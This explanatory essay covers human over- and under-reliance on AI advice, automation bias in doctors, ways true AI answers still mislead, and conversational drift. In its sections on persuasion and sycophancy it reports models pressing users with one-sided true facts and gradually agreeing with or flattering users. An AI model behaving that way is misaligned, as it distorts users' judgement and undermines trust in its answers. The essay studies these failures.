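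Psychologists have a standard measure of this ability to discriminate, called d′ ("d-prime"), which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply to AI recommendations:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means a person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The rates in the first experiment give a d′ of about 0.62. Someone with that score would pick the right answer from a pair of one right and one wrong about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

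### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep control of the reasoning. A governor who decides that the average test score matters and asks a chatbot to calculate it is offloading. If she asks the chatbot whether to buy the programme and takes its "yes" as her own conclusion, she has surrendered the judgement.

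The distinction between surrender and offloading is useful, but Shaw and Nave could not observe it directly, so they classified people by their answers. When the chatbot was wrong, they counted following it as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Across the three experiments, people surrendered in 73.2% of these cases and offloaded in 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

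Someone therefore counts as having surrendered even if they read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, or would have made the same mistake alone. The second case was probably common, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. So the 80% acceptance rate is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot changed someone's mind. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that it misled people, because the comparison group was tempted by the same wrong answers.

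People who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, as in Yazan and colleagues' study of who checks AI answers, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced their ratings.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, participants solved 32.6% of puzzles with the time limit and 46.9% with no limit. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Similar users with no time limit solved 20.4% when it was wrong.

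Time pressure made people less accurate, but it didn't clearly make them defer to the AI more. They followed 72.3% of the AI's wrong answers when they were hurried and 74.6% when they weren't. But when hurried people rejected a wrong answer, they had less time to find the right one.

The third experiment tested a remedy in which some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The table compares how well people in the first and third experiments told right AI answers from wrong ones, with d′ calculated from the overall acceptance rates.

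| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Pay and feedback made participants reject more than twice as many wrong answers without making them reject more right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. A general warning to distrust chatbots could reduce over-reliance just by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong.

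They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the money rather than the feedback. Feedback would also be harder to provide outside a laboratory. The governor, for example, won't learn tonight whether buying the programme was a mistake, and may never find out.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know enough to judge an answer can still decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

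The researchers chose details that rarely appear in writing, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. For example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. When asked what she drives, the model described a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her "practical and resourceful nature".

In the first experiment, people answered "I don't know" or an equivalent 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. The live model had sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers, and the share fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. Blank responses and random typing also counted as "I don't know", while a hedged guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. Some people who appeared to stop admitting doubt may therefore still have been unsure when they typed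 a guess.

Across the later experiments, accuracy also fell among people who weren't paid for it, from 27.5% of questions answered correctly without AI to 9.2% with it. This drop shows that people gave up correct answers they knew or could have guessed, because replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer wouldn't have lowered accuracy.

The researchers measured confidence in only one experiment, where it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. The figures for doubt, accuracy and confidence come from different experiments, but The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents them as though they all came from one group of people.

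In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fourth and fifth, these participants received a reminder of this at every question. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do above search results.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
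|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When they could choose whether to ask for advice, they asked somewhat less often, making 4.5 requests instead of 5.3 over the six questions in the fourth experiment. With AI available, they also got 5 to 7 more answers right in every hundred. But they admitted they didn't know far less often than people without AI. Based on the fourth experiment's figures, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

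Marcoccia and colleagues found that payment raised "I don't know" responses by similar amounts with and without AI, though the increase was not always significant. They had expected payment to make less difference when AI was available.

The gains were smaller than the one Shaw and Nave got from combining pay with feedback, which raised accuracy from 30.7% to 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong. Feedback may explain the difference. The type of question may also matter, because a motivated person can work out a puzzle by thinking but can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen.

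### Doctors and other professionals

Most of this research uses members of the public. 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did so, often with tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. One might expect professionals to do better, since they know the subject and are used to being responsible for decisions.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

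| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop may overstate the harm done by bad advice, because correct suggestions may have helped readers reach ratings they would otherwise have missed. Their accuracy without any suggestion could therefore have been lower than the figures in the middle column.

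The suggestions in that study were only ratings, while a chatbot can also give reasons for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether doctors made worse diagnoses when a language model's recommendations were wrong than when they were error-free. The doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model, but they still showed significant automation bias, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

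Good advice can help professionals as much as bad advice harms them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI support made them less accurate than they were without AI. Correct support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

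### Whether accepting the answers was reasonable

The main objection to these experiments is that the AI was wrong far too often. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, the radiologists' system was wrong on 30% of the later images, and the film advice was almost always wrong. Participants are used to chatbots that are usually right, and nobody tells them that this one is different. Accepting its answers may be a sensible policy that fails here because of how the experimenters set up the AI.

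Marcoccia and colleagues reply that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether a decision was sensible depends on what people could know when they made it. A right answer gained them 10 cents and a wrong one lost them 10 cents, so answering made money on average whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Someone who believed the AI was right 80% of the time would expect to gain 6 cents by repeating its answer, so it would be foolish for them to say "I don't know".

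That belief would have been understandable, because GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right when the researchers asked them the same six questions. However, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong.

Even Shaw and Nave's participants benefited from the chatbot on average. The chatbot was right on half of the puzzles, and people with access to it solved about 51%, compared with 46% for those without. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access would improve their scores whenever the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right on 95% of puzzles, they would solve about 69%.

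The objection explains less well how people judged individual answers. A puzzle contains everything needed to check the solution, so participants did not have to rely on the chatbot's reputation. Anyone who tested "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem would find that the total came to $1.20. Participants in the third experiment who got feedback could also learn how unreliable the chatbot was, but still accepted 57.7% of its wrong answers. The same group was right 64.2% of the time without the chatbot, so they had reason to trust themselves more than a source that was wrong half the time.

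The acceptance rates also measure only how often people accept a wrong answer once it has appeared, and better chatbots give fewer wrong answers. Nobody has yet shown how acceptance changes as errors become rarer. Marcoccia and colleagues say their experiments leave open whether "I don't know" responses would decline as much if the advice were usually correct. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as models improve, because the outputs will be more convincing. Research on luggage X-rays has found that people miss more of what they seldom see. Both the prediction and the X-ray findings suggest that people could accept a larger share of errors even as the number of errors falls.

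### Rejecting good advice

If accepting an AI's answers is often reasonable, refusing them has a downside too. Earlier research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite found that people often give other people's advice too little weight, typically moving only about a third of the way toward it.

Something similar happens with AI systems that classify images or texts. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it correctly contradicted their judgement, and they kept their judgement in 80% of the cases where it wrongly contradicted them.

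The AI correctly disagreed with people in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. People missed the correct decision in about 14% of all cases by rejecting good advice, and in less than 3% by switching to bad advice. In these datasets, people missed roughly five times as many correct decisions through under-reliance as through over-reliance.

In one task, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Working alone, they were right 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have been right more often if they had accepted more of its advice, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

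The acceptance rates from the ten datasets give a d′ of about 0.43, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but here they leaned toward rejecting it. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI contradicted a judgement the person had already formed, while many people ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet. A chatbot also explains itself in fluent prose, which may persuade people more than a label does. These are only possible explanations for the difference, because no single experiment here varied these conditions together.

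Chatbot users can also fail to benefit from a capable model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 improved modestly on patient-care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

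The doctors in the 2024 trial may have rejected good suggestions, or they may have asked questions that didn't elicit them. The score for the final diagnosis doesn't show which happened. In the second case, the doctors would not have under-relied on the AI in the strict sense, because they never saw the right answer.

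## Errors that remain when every fact is correct

After the school governor corrects the pupil count to 400, every claim in the chatbot's answer is true. But its advice to buy the reading programme is still poor, because it doesn't account for the comparison group.

### "Compared with what?"

The trial report gives the scores for both groups:

rise with the programme = 58 − 50 = 8 points

rise without the programme = 57 − 50 = 7 points

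difference = 8 − 7 = 1 point

Most of the eight points presumably came from something both groups had, such as ordinary lessons. If the programme costs £20 per pupil, the answer makes it look as though the school would pay £2.50 per point gained, when the real price is nearer £20 per point.

Checking each claim separately doesn't reveal this problem, because no statement in the answer mentions the other pupils. To find it, the governor has to think of asking "compared with what?" herself.

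Correcting the pupil count doesn't help her notice either. Suppose the two groups were the same size and individual pupils' gains had a standard deviation of 10 points. The table gives the usual 95% ranges for the rise on the programme and for the difference between the groups.

| | If the trial had 4,000 pupils | With the actual 400 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Rise on the programme | 7.6 to 8.4 points | 6.6 to 9.4 points |
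| Difference between the groups | 0.4 to 1.6 points | −1.0 to 3.0 points |

The eight-point rise looks secure with either pupil count, so the false figure mattered only to someone who was already comparing the groups. The difference between the groups would be small but fairly certain with 4,000 pupils, whereas with 400 it could easily be zero.

### Seven faults in one answer

Besides omissions, such as leaving out the comparison group, an answer whose claims are all true can have several other faults. The table illustrates them by adding invented details to the governor's case.

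| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaving out information that would change the reader's conclusion | The answer doesn't mention the comparison group. |
| One-sided selection | Choosing true facts that mostly favour one conclusion | It quotes two teachers who liked the programme and none of those who gave it up. |
| Framing | Posing the matter so that some conclusions seem natural and others are hard to see | It discusses whether to buy this programme, but not what else the money could pay for. |
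| Overgeneralization | Stating a result more broadly than the evidence supports | It says "pupils on the programme improve", but the trial included only eight-year-olds. |
| Invalid inference | Drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from true premises | Scores rose after the programme began, so the programme must have raised them. |
| Hidden value judgement | Relying on an unstated view of what matters | It recommends buying because scores rose, although the pupils enjoyed reading less. |
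| Answer to another question | Correctly answering something the user did not mean | The governor wants to know whether the programme works for struggling readers, and the answer is about the average pupil. |

The faults overlap. For example, leaving out the comparison group also hides the weakness of the inference. One-sided selection is harder to spot than a single omission because each missing fact may be unimportant on its own. All seven can appear in a single reply, without the changes that build up over a long conversation.

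### Missing context in answers about the news

Journalists have measured how often AI answers lack necessary context. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC and described it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions about current affairs to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on several criteria. One was context, meaning whether the answer gave a non-expert enough information and enough points of view to understand the matter without being misled.

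The journalists found significant problems with context in 14% of answers, with accuracy in 20% and with sourcing in 31%. Copilot had the highest rate of context problems, at 23%, compared with around 10% for each of the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers.

An answer could fail on several criteria at once, so the 14% may include answers that also had factual errors. The journalists may have applied different standards, since the rate ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, which gives them some reason to judge the answers harshly.

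The figures are also getting old. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in a round published in February 2025 to 37% in this one. The EBU was still citing the 2025 study when it called for rules on AI-generated news in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Today's assistants may well do better, but the examples still show how a true statement can mislead.

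The clearest example is ChatGPT's answer when the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analysed" extreme weather events in 2024. A reader would conclude that climate change made about 11% of them worse. But the researchers behind the figures had enough information to study only 29 of the events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Nobody knows whether the same share would hold for the other 190.

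A strict checker could object to the word "analysed", but without it every claim would have been true and the reader would still have believed the figure was 11%. The missing number, 29, was in the source ChatGPT cited.

Other answers in the study had different faults from those in the table. When Czech Radio asked what China exports, Copilot drew on an article about a debate between two opposing views but reported only one. In an answer about climate change for the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO, ChatGPT mentioned "positive steps". The broadcasters pointed out that "positive" is a value judgement, because some people would consider the same measures inadequate or harmful.

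The broadcasters also asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that he had started one aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told VRT that its main target was the European Union. Canada, Mexico and the EU all faced tariffs, so each answer had some basis, but someone who read only the first would get a different idea of the dispute from someone who read only the second. Each broadcaster had asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which probably explains some of the difference, though the two assistants may have differed anyway.

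The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which classifies the study's errors, includes an invalid inference by Perplexity. The Georgian broadcaster GPB had asked whether Elon Musk made a Nazi salute. Perplexity said that GPB's website had no information about this, and concluded that, according to the website, he did not make one. Even if the site had never covered the story, that would not mean it denied the salute.

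Sometimes it is easy to notice that an AI has answered the wrong question. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot didn't mention the calculation and instead said that Brexit had helped Britain avoid tariffs considered for the EU. The mistake is harder to notice in the governor's case, because an answer about the average pupil looks like an answer to her question.

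### Summaries that go further than the research

Models often state research findings more broadly than the researchers did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three features that broaden a conclusion:

- an unqualified statement about a whole group, such as "parental warmth is protective", instead of one about the people studied
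- the present tense, so that a treatment that helped patients in a trial becomes one that helps patients
- a recommendation, where the researchers may only have described a result

They called a conclusion with any of these features "generalized". The table shows what share of 100 medical abstracts, and of the newer models' summaries of them, had a generalized conclusion. The last column covers summaries requested with the added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

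| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA broader, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's became narrower. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also recommend Claude for summarizing research because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is weak evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 40% rate was twice that of the abstracts, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

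One study found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA summarized this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, so a doctor might read it as a general conclusion about the drug rather than the result of one study.

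Peters and Chin-Yee also gave three of the models 100 full medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Press officers might not have done as well as the experts, because they have more reason to exaggerate.

These percentages measure wording. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and they counted changes as slight as "was associated" becoming "is associated", which would mislead few readers. So the 65% rate for ChatGPT-4o doesn't mean that two thirds of its summaries would have misled a doctor.

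Even a summary that copies the researchers' own sentence can give the wrong impression. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. Some conclusions were unqualified, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others used the past tense or words like "might". Laypeople rated the unqualified conclusions as more credible and applicable to more people than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still, although the researchers had predicted that AI models would give lower ratings than laypeople. A model may therefore repeat a sentence that other scientists would read with reservations to someone who doesn't know about those reservations.

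The part of a paper that the model reads also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, where researchers usually explain their doubts. The study tested one model on papers from a few journals, all from the same publisher. If the pattern is common, a summary could match the abstract and still overstate what the researchers concluded.

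Readers may not notice what a fluent summary leaves out, because it is pleasant to read. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that when researchers simply ask people which summary they prefer, people may choose a model's fluent text even if it covers too little.

### Persuasion with true claims

Selecting true facts can change what people believe. The best evidence comes from models that researchers told to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Nineteen models tried to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.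 The researchers also used a model to rate the accuracy of the persuading models' 466,769 factual claims, and professional fact-checkers rated a sample for comparison.

Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested, ahead of telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

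Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the instruction to use facts made some models less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. So the instruction gave people more true claims as well as more false ones, roughly 16 true and 10 false compared with at most about 8 true and 2 false.

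The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use made-up information, and this did not significantly change how persuasive it was. That test is not very informative, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

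If a fact-checker had removed every false claim from one of those GPT-4o conversations, about 16 true ones would have remained, all supporting the same side. The experiments don't show how persuasive those true claims would have been on their own, because no group had a conversation in which every claim was true. They also don't prove that the number of claims was responsible for the persuasion, since telling a model to use facts changes what it says and how it says it.

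A chatbot answering the governor's question doesn't normally have instructions to persuade her, so the effect on her may not be the same size. The measured effect would be more relevant if she were using a chatbot on the publisher's own website. Also, the participants were paid volunteers, and people at home may not discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. However, a month after talking to GPT-4o in the first experiment, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion.

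A slanted writing assistant can influence people even when they are writing their own text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts and the writers' own views, as measured in a survey afterwards. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary writing assistants are slanted, but checking facts would do little to protect people from suggestions that are mostly opinion.

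### A correct fact with the wrong meaning

Sometimes an answer reports an event correctly but misunderstands it. *The gap between facts and understanding* (Burzlaff, 2026) describes a case from Burzlaff's seminar at Cornell University, in which students watch recorded interviews with Holocaust survivors and then give the transcripts to an AI model. One survivor described a reunion with her brother in Auschwitz. The model called it an emotional moment that must have comforted her. A student who had watched the video knew that the survivor had seen her brother being led to the gas chambers.

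The reunion took place, so checking that fact would have found no error. The model's mistake was to add comfort, based on what reunions usually mean. One could call this a false claim about the survivor's feelings, and a careful reader of the transcript might have questioned it. But Burzlaff argues that a transcript leaves out pauses, gestures and changes of voice, which carry much of an interview's meaning. Another student disputed a model's description of a survivor as "flat and detached" because she had seen the survivor's gestures and facial expressions.

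These are a teacher's examples, chosen to explain his course, so they don't show how often models make such mistakes. He also describes a model detecting that one survivor repeated the phrase "no question about it" at moments of intense recall, a pattern a listener might have sensed without being able to identify it. His students could correct the model because they had watched the videos before they saw its interpretation. Someone who started with the model's account would have had less reason to doubt it.

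### Would a more thorough check be enough?

One could argue that all of these are failures of verification, because a thorough checker would look for missing facts as well as false ones. On this view, the governor's mistake was that she stopped checking too early.

This is partly right, because the missing information was often in the source. The other group's scores were in the trial report, the number 29 was in the weather source, and the 26 weeks were in the dulaglutide abstract. Overgeneralized conclusions are also claims, so a checker can compare their scope with the source. The EBU's toolkit treats unjustified generalizations and faulty logic as accuracy problems. Listing a document's facts first also helps find omissions, as it did for Fox and colleagues' AI judges.

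But a trial report contains hundreds of facts that the answer leaves out, including the names of the schools and the dates of the tests. The checker has to judge which of them matter, and that depends on what the governor is deciding. The comparison group matters because she wants to know what the programme would add. She could ignore it if she only wanted to know how well the pupils could read by the end of the trial.

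The reply also fails when the missing information isn't in the source. Suppose the trial had no comparison group, and its report said only that the scores of 400 pupils rose from 50 to 58. The answer would match the report completely, and a search for omitted results would find none. But the rise still wouldn't show that the programme raised the scores, because the pupils might have improved just as much without it. The governor can see this without opening another document, but only if she thinks about how else the scores could have risen.

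Checking sources can't reveal some other faults, for similar reasons. She can't look up whether one extra point is worth £20 a pupil, or whether higher scores matter more than enjoying books. No source would show that she meant struggling readers when she typed "pupils", although a colleague who knew the school might guess.

A definition of verification broad enough to include all of this would cover deciding what the question is, what would count as an answer, and what the school should value. Calling these decisions verification wouldn't change the work involved. Once the governor has thought to ask "compared with what?", she can usually find the answer by ordinary verification, in this case by looking up the other group's scores, which takes a minute or two.

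## How a conversation drifts

The governor will probably ask follow-up questions, and each one could move the conversation away from what she wanted to know. A conversation drifts when the question, the assumptions or the position gradually changes without anyone deciding to change it.

### Five turns about the reading programme

Suppose the governor has corrected the pupil count and carries on. Every statement the chatbot makes below is true.

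| Turn | The governor asks | The chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should we buy this reading programme? | In a trial of 400 pupils, the scores of those on it rose from 50 to 58, so it looks worth considering. |
| 2 | What did the schools do to get that rise? | Pupils used the programme four times a week, and their teachers had two days of training. |
| 3 | Which of our classes should start? | The pupils in the trial were eight years old, so your class of that age is the closest match. |
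| 4 | What would it cost for that class? | At £20 per pupil, a class of 30 would cost £600. |
| 5 | How do we present it to the board? | Open with the eight-point rise, then set out the timetable, the training and the cost. |

The question has drifted from whether to buy the programme to how to win approval for it. At turn 2 the governor's wording implies that the programme caused the rise, and the chatbot answers as if it did. She has gone from being unsure at turn 1 to being ready to recommend the purchase at turn 5. Yet only the first reply contained any evidence about whether the programme works, and that reply left out the seven-point rise in the comparison group.

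These changes can happen separately. She could ask "should we buy it?" five times and still grow more confident. A change of question also isn't always drift. If she had weighed the first reply and decided to buy, the other four turns would be sensible planning.

The chatbot contributes to the drift because each reply depends on the conversation so far. By turn 5, the conversation includes several exchanges that treat the purchase as settled, so advice on presenting it is a natural continuation. The essay *Why Critical Thinking Frameworks Don't Work on AI Content* argues that a model's answer forms around the assumptions in the question and so seems to confirm them. The reader then judges the answer by the same assumptions. Osler's account of how users and models produce false beliefs together starts from a similar exchange.

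The essay offers no data, but one study provides evidence for its first step. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on health, science and general-knowledge questions that contained false assumptions. Models trained to reason at length failed to challenge 26% to 42% of these assumptions, doing only slightly better than other models. The governor's assumption is probably harder to catch, because it is unsupported rather than plainly false.

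### Models that lose track

Models make assumptions too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models 600 tasks, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. A model received the instructions either all at once or piece by piece from a simulated user. In one task, for example, the user first asked how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later added that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that some melt.

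Scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1's score on the arithmetic problems fell from 92% to 71%. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then build on that solution even after new information had made it wrong.

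Something similar could happen to the governor. If she mentions at turn 4 that she is worried about struggling readers, the chatbot may adjust its existing plan for a whole class instead of reconsidering whether the programme suits those readers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation and attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a loss of ability. Both explanations lead to similar advice, since a user who states the full request plainly leaves the model less to guess.

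The simulated users in the 2025 study always supplied everything the model needed by the end, which real users may not do. The models tested are also old by now, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still do worse over several turns. Their training method restored 92% to 100% of single-turn performance in small models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models retrieve documents doesn't remove the effect, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

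Performance also drops in real conversations, although the cause is less clear. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on patients' medical questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 later in the conversation. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole drop.

### The pull towards agreement

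Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. One cause is training on human ratings, because people often rate agreeable answers highly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists different behaviors that researchers measure as sycophancy: agreeing with false claims, siding with users in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they frame a situation.

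The governor's chatbot did the last of these. It never praised her, but it helped her present the purchase without asking whether she had decided on it. Whether that counts as sycophancy is debatable, since most people who ask for help with a presentation want just that, but the effect on her thinking is the same either way. Models also sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects, but the governor never objected.

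Agreement often builds gradually. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' positions over five turns in 289 conversations. Models drifted towards the user's side in 51% of the conversations where the user asked for their opinion directly, and in 36% of those where the user drew it out through debate. The debate figure is lower because models tended to concede from the first turn, which left less room to drift. In the longer conversations studied in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a measure of agreement rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 around turn 20, while rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

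*FIGS* (2026) points out that an earlier test of sycophancy labels each reply separately as for, against or neutral, so it can't detect a model that gradually accommodates the user without changing sides. Such a test would flag none of the governor's five replies.

Newer models have improved unevenly. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on messages likely to provoke flattery, deference and seven other faults, such as posing as a person. The two best models came out in September 2026. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks on opening messages and 20.1% in longer conversations, and GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and 24.0%. The rates rose partly because each check in a longer conversation covered several replies, and one bad reply was enough to fail it. Failure rates in everyday use should be lower, because the researchers chose messages that tend to cause trouble.

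### Six true facts

Simple arithmetic shows how much selected true facts can strengthen a belief. Suppose the governor thinks there is a 50% chance that the programme works, which is odds of 1 to 1. Over the conversation she learns six true facts in its favour, such as a satisfied teacher or a school that renewed its subscription. Each is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the programme works as if it doesn't. This number is the fact's likelihood ratio. If the facts are independent, each one multiplies her odds by 1.5:

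odds after six facts = 1 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4

probability = 11.4 ÷ (11.4 + 1) ≈ 92%

That would be correct if she had come across the six facts at random. But suppose the chatbot was looking for support, and could have found six such facts whether or not the programme worked. Even a poor programme that has sold to hundreds of schools will have six satisfied teachers. Then the chatbot was equally likely to find them either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 50%.

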